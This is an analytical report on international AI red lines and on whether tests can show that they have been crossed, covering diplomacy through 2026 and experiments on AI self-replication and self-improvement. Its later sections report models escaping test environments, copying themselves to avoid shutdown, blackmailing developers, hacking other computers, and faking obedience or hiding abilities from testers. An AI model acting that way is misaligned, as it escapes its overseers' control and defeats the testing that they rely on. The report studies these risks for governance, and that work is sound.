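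The Security Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, in a meeting convened by France that was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked governments to set safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, turned the request down, saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build a new global structure, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*.

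A few days later, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would reject any "globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Within a year, Washington had accepted that it should talk to other governments about dangerous AI, but it still opposed giving an international body authority over it. This is consistent with the administration's domestic policy. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before they release it, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

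### A lead lost to a cheat

A binding limit disadvantages an honest state more than a dishonest one. If a rival cheats in secret, the honest state may lose its lead before it finds out, and if progress is very fast by then, it may be unable to regain it. This objection requires only that China could cheat and Washington could find out too late, not that cheating is likely. American officials also want the lead for its own sake, since CSIS describes the purpose of US policy on AI exports as continued technological dominance.

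Some of the best replies come from *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one paper, James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, because a country with far better AI still could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. Either task is enormously complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and computers cut off from any network. If he is right, a state that cheated on an agreement would gain less than Washington fears, and a state that complied could survive discovering the cheating late.

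Fearon's argument would reassure a government only if it believed him. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do, so a state might attack a rival because it feared a breakthrough that was technically impossible.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputes the value of a lead in AI. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that as AI becomes more capable, the consequences will grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic failures. He forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027. If he is right about the corner-cutting, a state that refuses a red line in order to protect its lead may raise its own risk of having the first accident.

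Dong, the Chinese scholar who favours mechanisms over goodwill, adds that the Cold War powers relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections rather than waiting until they trusted each other. But Dong concedes that AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Fearon and Brundage give reasons to think a state could tolerate being cheated, but to detect the cheating it would still need verification methods, which are mostly under development.

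Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to let the AI race continue. She thinks the danger lies in the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do and are liable to miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. By the same reasoning, a red line that slowed AI down would prolong the time in which governments lack warning. Her argument depends heavily on transparency, however. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely, and a fast, secret race would leave states just as uncertain about their rivals, with less time to correct mistakes.

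### Who would write the definitions

Every red line needs a definition, and some governments worry more about who writes it than about the AI it would forbid. Kratsios expressed this fear when he spoke of a "scheme of control". An international body with the power to prohibit "unacceptable" systems could later stretch the word to cover a competitor's product or a technology it disliked. American delegates made a similar complaint in November 2026, when a UN committee voted on a draft resolution about AI, saying that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

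Dong has the same fear about the Americans. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", because they shield chosen companies and make export controls sound respectable. Dong's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic first offered only to selected institutions in April 2026. American institutions had largely written the standards that classed it as dangerous, and Dong thinks access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. Dong still calls AI safety a legitimate and crucial aim, but complains that outsiders can't tell whether a government is pursuing it or shutting out a competitor.

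Supporters of red lines can reply that narrow definitions are hard to abuse. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave some when he called for international red lines on 7 September 2026. He told the Human Rights Council that AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being switched off. It would be hard to stretch that description to cover an ordinary chatbot from a rival country. But *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that both had already happened in some form. OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than one laboratory has published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail.

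A definition precise enough to prevent abuse may therefore prohibit products that leading American companies have already built. The rule would then be more serious, but Washington would be less likely to accept it. Dong proposes that third parties run tests that anyone can repeat, so that neither country has to take the other's word for a result. These tests would make it harder to cheat on the measurements, though governments could still argue about what to measure.

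### The price in useful AI

American officials talk more about AI's benefits than about cheating. They argue that AI will bring economic growth and scientific progress, that central control would delay both, and that countries that adopt American technology will share in the gains.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that agreement can lower costs. He said in Geneva in July that when countries use the same tests, a product that passes in one can be sold in another, whereas "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs", according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In November he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nuclear energy is a weak example for persuading American deregulators, who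 may well blame safety rules for how few reactors get built. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, went further and told the Council in September that the huge benefits of AI would be available only once regulation was in place, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

Some red lines would slow useful AI more than others. Few companies have a commercial reason to sell a system that copies itself without permission, so banning such systems would cost little beyond the testing. MIRI's proposed limit on training would be more disruptive, because dozens of existing models already exceed it. The objection about lost benefits is therefore strong against a low cap on computing power but rather weak against a short list of prohibited behaviours, unless regulators demand the near-certain proof of safety that some supporters want.

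### Why arms control suits software badly

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, make the most developed scholarly case against a treaty. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the economy and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas AI is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian versions are often functionally identical. To be sure that a system was not a weapon, an inspector would need deep access to military and commercial secrets, which no great power is likely to allow. The editors report that the other contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

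As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or specific safety protocols, rather than try to limit AI itself. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products, exclude other companies from valuable markets and help with compliance costs.

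The dead zone is a serious obstacle for a red line on use, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, because an inspector has to know what a system is for. A ban on unapproved self-replication applies equally to a bank's software and an army's, so the inspector need not tell them apart. He would still have to examine the system, which both the bank and the army would object to. The cap on computing power avoids part of the problem because large data centres, like nuclear facilities, are visible from outside. A cartel that made military AI recognisable would help prevent some wars, but would do nothing about a civilian laboratory that lost control of its own model. Like a treaty, it would also need American and Chinese cooperation.

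### China's position

China sounds far more willing than the United States. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain "under human control", according to Dong. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight.

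China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and at the July 2026 conference 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, but Tanner and colleagues think China wants to create an alternative structure for governing AI.

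None of these statements names a capability that Chinese developers must not build, or offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese laboratory. China also risks little by supporting oversight in general while it can rely on the United States to block it. Nobody will know how far China would go until Washington puts a specific proposal to it. Russia's deputy ambassador took a firmer position at the September meeting. He agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that international talks must proceed by consensus among governments.

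### The line both powers have endorsed

The clearest red line that both the United States and China have accepted concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, though no other government took part. This red line restricts how AI is used and needs no forecast.

The two presidents made a political statement, not a treaty. They didn't say how either country would detect a violation by the other or what the consequence would be, and neither country is going to let foreigners examine its nuclear command system. The statement was probably possible because it required no change, as neither country is known to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine. It still has some value, because an official or general who later proposed doing so would have to argue against the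 president's public statement. Guterres was not satisfied, and warned the Security Council in November 2026 that connecting AI to nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe".

### Everyone in one room

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI at which all 193 member states had a seat, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The meeting produced no red lines, and the General Assembly had not set it up to do so. Six months of consultation had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups ranked safety first, but governments alone put help with building AI capacity first, apparently because many of them worry more about being left behind by AI than about losing control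 of it.

The UN's scientific panel presented its first report there. Its 40 members warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. That is close to an argument for red lines. But the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore alert governments to changes, but it will not advise them on how to respond. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

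### A body that would convene states

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued by a group of leaders on 21 September 2026, urges UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". No other governments have come as close to describing a trigger. The call also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

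The signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission also signed. Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, which may be why some reports counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and Russia did not sign, although the statement remains open to others.

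Three of the four parts of a tripwire are there in outline: the line is a capability threshold, the observer is the new institution or whoever it relies on for verification, and the response is a meeting. Fixing the meeting in advance would matter, even though it may seem a weak response to a dangerous AI system, because governments would no longer have to agree that a development was alarming before they could agree to discuss it.

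However, the leaders named no thresholds or indicators (the evidence that would show a crossing), and asked only that states "explore" the institution. By the UN panel's figures, the signatories have at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A crossing would most likely take place in an American or Chinese laboratory, which their institution would have no right to inspect.

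### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the US and Chinese governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Officials had held a first AI dialogue that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthrough at the summit, though some experts thought that such working channels could keep problems from escalating.

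Neither country promised to refrain from anything, so there was no red line. Stan noticed that the White House also did not explain what would count as an incident, although American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). As late as 17 November, it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

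The channel would rely on each government to report on its own developers. This could be very useful after an accident that both sides want to contain. If an American model escaped and started attacking computers in China, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was not an act of war. But no government will call its rival to report that a secret project is going well, so the channel would not warn either side of the progress it most fears from the other.

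### Accords, calls and appeals in the autumn

On 29 September several AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). No other government took part. In early December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord shows that the administration objects less to outside checks than to foreign ones, and auditors who gain experience under it could one day check compliance with an international rule. For now, their reports would reassure the Chinese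 government no more than Chinese audits would reassure the US government.

France tried to build a wider group with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta were among those that did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Since each signatory decides what is appropriate, it is hard to see how one could break the testing promise.

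On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks. He did not propose a specific baseline, and he has no power to impose any of these measures.

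In the same week, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. (A Russian state agency's report, Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), gives 42 abstentions.) The draft supports the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. It does not cover military uses, and it forbids nothing. The United States, the EU countries, Britain, Canada and Japan voted against it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described their objections as mainly procedural, and Ireland complained for the EU that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. Several of these governments had called for a new international institution two months earlier, in September. Their votes were not inconsistent with that call, since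 the two documents have little in common, but the dispute suggests that diplomats could find much to disagree about in a treaty that did forbid something.

None of these statements creates a legal obligation to respect a red line. The table compares the main statements on three parts of a tripwire: the line, the observer and the response.

| Statement | Who joined | Line | Observer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
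| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | United States and China | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | None | None |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members; the US took part at working level | None | None, though a scientific panel reports on the evidence | None |
| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US or China | Capability thresholds, not yet defined | An institution that states would explore creating | States meet |
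| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | United States and China | None, and "incident" has no public definition | Each government, for its own country's models | A warning to the other government |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | AI companies and the US president | None reported; standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 | Company safety teams and outside auditors | None reported |
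| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, without the US or China | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Shared alerts |
| Guterres's appeals, November 2026 | The Secretary-General alone | Common baselines, which states would have to agree | Independent oversight | Safeguards, not specified |

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. As of early December, none exists, and governments have not taken the smaller steps the campaign listed either. The General Assembly has not invited states to negotiate on red lines, and no group of ministers has launched negotiations. The leaders' call in September came closest, but its signatories asked others to explore creating an institution and did not start talks on what it would forbid. The AI resolution that Russia is taking to the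 full General Assembly in December is about development. Barring a major surprise, governments will miss the deadline.

Governments were aware of the issue. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Other escapes had followed the one at OpenAI in July, and on the day of the Security Council meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Governments responded by asking for testing, reporting and further talks, which commit them to much less than a prohibition would.

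The next opportunities all fall in 2027. Guterres's timetable for a global framework runs until late November, and the second UN dialogue meets in May. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Miliband has promised to make control of AI central to its discussions and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The United States, also a member, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

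## Whether tests can show that a red line has been crossed

The leaders who called for a new institution in September 2026 wanted it to convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. Somebody would first have to test a system and report a result that other governments believed. The Beijing line on replication and improvement forbids any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It is a good test case because researchers have run experiments on both self-copying and self-improvement.

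### The replication tests of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that AI had already crossed the line on replication. They tested two language models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with around 70 billion weights. They connected each model to a scaffold, a program that lets a model plan and type commands into a computer. Then they told it to replicate itself on the local device and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

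Neither system ever refused the order. Some trials failed through clumsy mistakes. In three, Llama did not work out what replication involved, and sometimes it started a dummy program instead of the model the copy needed. In another, a system shut down the program running its own model because of a suspected conflict with another program.

In March 2025 the Fudan group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 replicated themselves at least once. The best two succeeded in seven of ten trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

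The task was also harder than before. The system had to log in to obtain a separate container (a sealed-off virtual computer), move its own files there, and start both the model and the scaffold. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to notice the gap. The larger models had two hours, meant to represent the time before a human supervisor noticed. Success correlated with general ability, and no model that scored below 39 on a broad public benchmark replicated.

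In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. Black and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's hands, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. They wrote 20 families of tasks and tried them on five leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions. The models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replication yet, but that they were improving fast.

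| | Fudan, December 2024 | Fudan, March 2025 | RepliBench, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems tested | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Task | Make a running copy on the same device | Make a running copy in a separate container | 20 families of tasks, each covering a part of replication |
| Best result | 9 trials out of 10 | 7 trials out of 10 | Better than even odds within ten attempts in 15 of 20 families |
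| Researchers' verdict | Red line crossed | 11 systems can already replicate | No credible threat yet |

### Why the verdicts differed

The Fudan researchers tested whether a system could go through the whole process on computers prepared for it. The British researchers tested whether it could manage each part in conditions resembling the outside world, where companies that rent out computers check customers' identities and expect payment. A model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail the British one.

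The wording of the Beijing line does not settle which test is right. Strictly, the Fudan systems had human approval, since the researchers had ordered them to replicate. But the line concerns what a system can do, and a system that can copy itself when told to could presumably carry out the same steps without being told. A test that includes such an order does not show whether the system would ever replicate on its own initiative. In the 2025 study, Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without an explicit instruction. Their first study had a weaker version of this, because the researchers, playing a "bad actor", had added code that ordered the system to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived, so the initiative was human.

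Assistance is harder to judge. The researchers gave each system its own weights in a folder and powerful chips to run on, and in the second study they also gave it the login details for the new container. They did not count any of this as assistance, because they provided it before the trial began and nobody intervened afterwards. Someone who thinks the hard part of replication is obtaining weights, money and computers would say that the systems received most of the assistance they needed.

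The Fudan group chose open models because a copied scaffold still depends on a company's servers if the model's weights are kept there. The company can then switch off both the original and the copy. The same model may therefore be able to replicate on a rented computer that holds its weights, but not inside a well-guarded data centre. A usable red line would have to specify the surroundings in which a system must not be "able" to copy itself, and the Beijing line does not.

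OpenAI and Google had previously tested more capable models on parts of the task and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues argue that these tests failed to draw out what the models could do. Weaker models succeeded with their own scaffold, which required a model to plan three steps ahead and write down what it still lacked. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it because the companies had not published enough detail about their scaffolds. Some of the companies' tasks were also harder in one respect. Google's test used its real cloud service, whereas Pan and colleagues built a local imitation for ethical reasons.

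In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed both lines of work in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They asked whether each experiment measured the intended ability, whether it covered all of that ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of them scored each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. They found that the Fudan work weakly supported the claim that AI can replicate autonomously and that RepliBench gave weak evidence against it, so they rated the overall evidence "speculative", their lowest grade.

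### Replication in 2026

That rating is already somewhat out of date. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that such reviews may always lag behind the newest models.

Researchers have since made the tests stricter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which applies the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, defines replication as putting a complete working copy of the system, including the weights and everything needed to run them, onto other machines without human supervision. In one of its scenarios, an agent has to keep a busy service running, and in another, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources. These scenarios are closer to ordinary work than a direct order to replicate, and can help show what a system does when copying itself is convenient but not required.

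In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that language models can break into other computers and copy themselves there. This weakens an obvious objection to the Fudan studies, that a system would need a researcher to give it the login details. The paper warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release such a system deliberately. It also considers the possibility that a system spreads on its own initiative.

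If one goes by the words of the Beijing line, AI has crossed the half that concerns replication. Systems exist that can make working copies of themselves with no human help during the process. But the scientists who drew the line were worried about losing control, and a copy in a laboratory container is easy to delete. To escape control, a system would also have to keep its copies running while people tried to find them and shut them down. (The OpenAI model that broke out of its testing environment in July 2026 did not necessarily replicate either, since a model can act on outside computers while its weights stay where they are.)

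Better experiments may not fully close this gap. The most realistic test of whether a system could survive on the open internet would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore suspect that strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to get. A government that insisted on such evidence before acting would have to wait until an accident provided it.

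### How much of AI research AI does

The evidence on self-improvement comes partly from AI companies' records of how they work and partly from experiments in which researchers give an AI agent a research problem.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. They still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

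A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Then in November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true. The newspaper describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems, and a company can benefit a good deal from that help while its scientists remain involved throughout.

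Experiments test more directly what AI can do without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers asked two models to devise a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the human technique, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and the researchers put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a technique that did not improve performance.

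*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and had the paper's authors grade the result. The agents did all the engineering on two such projects without human help, but the authors rejected both results. This suggests that AI can already do much of the work of research unaided but is considerably worse at producing findings an expert would accept.

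These results go out of date quickly. Epoch AI could not repeat its experiment fairly on the next models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, because they had probably learned about the human technique in training. Even so, they did not fully match it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, found that almost all controlled test results came from models older than the ones then doing most of the research it covered, so a regulator who relied on published tests would usually be judging last year's systems. In one test built from machine-learning contests, the top score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026.

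### Approval, assistance and improvement

Whether this evidence shows that any company has crossed the Beijing line on self-improvement depends almost entirely on how an inspector interprets three words in the line's text.

| Word | A reading on which companies are still within the line | A reading on which some may have crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A manager has approved the project | A person has to approve each change |
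| Assistance | Anything people contribute, including the choice of problem | Only help given while the AI is working on the task |
| Improvement | A better model, built by AI from start to finish | Any change that makes a model or its training better |

Google DeepMind's figure implies that about 12% of code changes needed no human to steer or contribute. If one of these made training the next model slightly more efficient, the wording of the red line would allow two conclusions. On the readings in the right-hand column, the company's AI has already improved itself without assistance. On the readings in the middle column, the line has not been crossed, because a person chose the goal and paid for the chips, and the change was only a small part of building a model.

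Even the word "and" is ambiguous. A company's lawyer could argue that the line forbids only self-improvement that has neither approval nor assistance, in which case a signed approval alone would permit it.

Another limit of the 88% figure is that it shows how AI is used, while the red line concerns what AI can do. A company may keep people involved because its AI would fail without them, or because its rules require it. In the second case, the AI could already have crossed the line and the figure would be the same. Code changes also differ in importance. An AI might make 99% of them unaided and still depend on people for the few decisions that matter most, or it might make only a small share that includes a breakthrough.

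Epoch AI's experiment comes closer to testing ability, but it leaves open how large an improvement must be to cross the line. The Beijing line has no minimum. Working without human help, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain from one human method, which is still an improvement. Most people would hesitate to call that the start of a catastrophe, particularly as Sol was not building its own successor. If any improvement counts, the line is too low to be of much use, and if only a large one does, governments need to agree on a number.

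Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one threshold for acceleration, meaning how much faster AI makes research, and another for automation, meaning how much of the research AI can do without people. The company expects the two to appear together, but either could matter alone. A laboratory might progress dangerously fast even if its scientists still approved everything, and a fully automated laboratory might be slow because it lacked chips. The Beijing line covers only automation. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached.

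How much AI accelerates research is hard to measure because other things speed up research at the same time. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting, but the company also had far more computing power than a year earlier. Google DeepMind's newest model scored unusually high on an internal index, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. An outsider who saw only the faster progress could not have told whether AI was responsible.

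*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the existing evidence insufficient to measure how far companies had automated AI research. It also warned that the most extreme scenarios are hard to detect or rule out beforehand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests looking beyond test scores, for example at how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. A government could require domestic companies to report such figures. They would be more informative than any single test, but someone would still have to decide which combination of them meant that a red line had been crossed.

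### "Unduly", "substantially", "serious"

The other Beijing lines have the same weakness, and for them there is less evidence to argue about.

One red line is that no AI system should "substantially" increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but the result depends on who the people are. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and an expert's from 40% to 50%. The beginner's chance grows tenfold but is still only 1%, while the expert's grows by a quarter, which means ten more weapons for every 100 experts who try. Either increase could count as substantial, and a regulator who tested only beginners would miss the second. The result also depends on what the people without the model can use instead, since a model looks more dangerous if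 they have no internet connection than if they have a good library.

The line on cyberattacks depends on "serious" financial losses. A loss that would ruin a small firm might be negligible for a bank. Testers cannot cause a real loss, so they have to let the system attack an imitation network and estimate what the same attack would have cost on a real one. OpenAI had full access to its own model and had written its own definition, but in August 2026 it could say only that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may have critical cyber capabilities". A foreign inspector with less access is unlikely to be more certain.

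"Unduly", in the line on power seeking, is even worse because it contains no quantity. A tester could replace it with something observable, such as whether an agent obtained money, access or computing power that its user had not granted. That rule would be much better for most purposes, but it would miss an agent whose user had carelessly granted it everything, which may be the more dangerous case.

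If a red line is a precise number, developers can aim to stay just below it. States have done much the same by seizing islands in the grey areas of one another's red lines. A precise rule still seems better for a tripwire, because if governments have to debate what "unduly" means after it has been triggered, they have not fixed the condition in advance.

### False alarms and missed crossings

Any test can flag a system that has not crossed the red line or miss one that has. The Fudan studies can illustrate both errors.

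If the replication line is meant to prevent loss of control, the December 2024 announcement looks in hindsight like a false alarm. The systems could copy themselves, but people did not lose control of them. Under the scientists' original 2023 proposal, crossing the line would have required immediately terminating models that millions of developers were already using. The problem was more with the line than with the experiment, because the line was low enough for a modest model on a personal computer to cross.

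But the second study also suggests that earlier testers missed crossings. Pan and colleagues inferred from the models' release dates that the ability to replicate may have existed since June 2024, half a year before they first reported it. Anybody could have downloaded such a model during that time, while the leading companies were publishing reassuring results about stronger models.

Small numbers of trials make misses more likely. A system that succeeds once in ten attempts on average will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never replicated in the 2025 study might have done so with more attempts. Testers would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a system that succeeds once in 100 attempts. Even a 1% rate, which would be an unremarkable failure rate for many products, matters for a system that runs thousands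 of times a day, because it needs to replicate only once.

Testers can miss fewer crossings by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but this produces more false alarms, and when real crossings are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose that two models out of 100 have crossed a line, and that a test catches 90% of real crossings and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. It will raise about seven alarms, of which about five will be false. That error rate may be acceptable to a regulator who responds by ordering more tests, but sabotaging a data centre on the basis of such an alarm would be reckless. How accurate a test must be therefore depends on the response it triggers. A state could attach mild responses to early-warning thresholds and reserve severe ones for results that several independent testers had confirmed.

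### Models that mislead their testers

So far the errors have come from badly chosen tests, vague words and bad luck. More trials and better definitions would reduce these errors, but they would not help much if the system being tested were itself causing the error.

The other four Beijing lines depend on the one against deception. If a system misleads its testers, the tests can't reliably show that it has crossed a line, so the crossing may not trigger a response even when the line, the observer and the response are all in place.

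A clean test result is less informative if models can hide forbidden abilities. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has such an ability, and their test detects it nine times out of ten when the model doesn't hide it and never raises a false alarm. If models never hide the ability, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If models with the ability hide it half of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. If they always hide it, the chance stays at 10%. The testers also couldn't tell from the result which of these situations they were in.

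The evidence that today's models could consistently behave differently in tests is incomplete. Uuk and colleagues found more studies of strategic deception than of any other property they examined, including several independent demonstrations of models that appeared to fake obedience or scheme against instructions. They rated the claim that models have this tendency only "weakly plausible", because many of the experiments used artificial prompts and it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern. A model would also need some situational awareness, which includes knowledge of itself and its circumstances, because it would find it hard to behave differently in a test it could not recognise. Uuk and colleagues leaned against the claim that models have this awareness. The best-designed study found little of it, though more generous scoring could have reversed the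 judgement.

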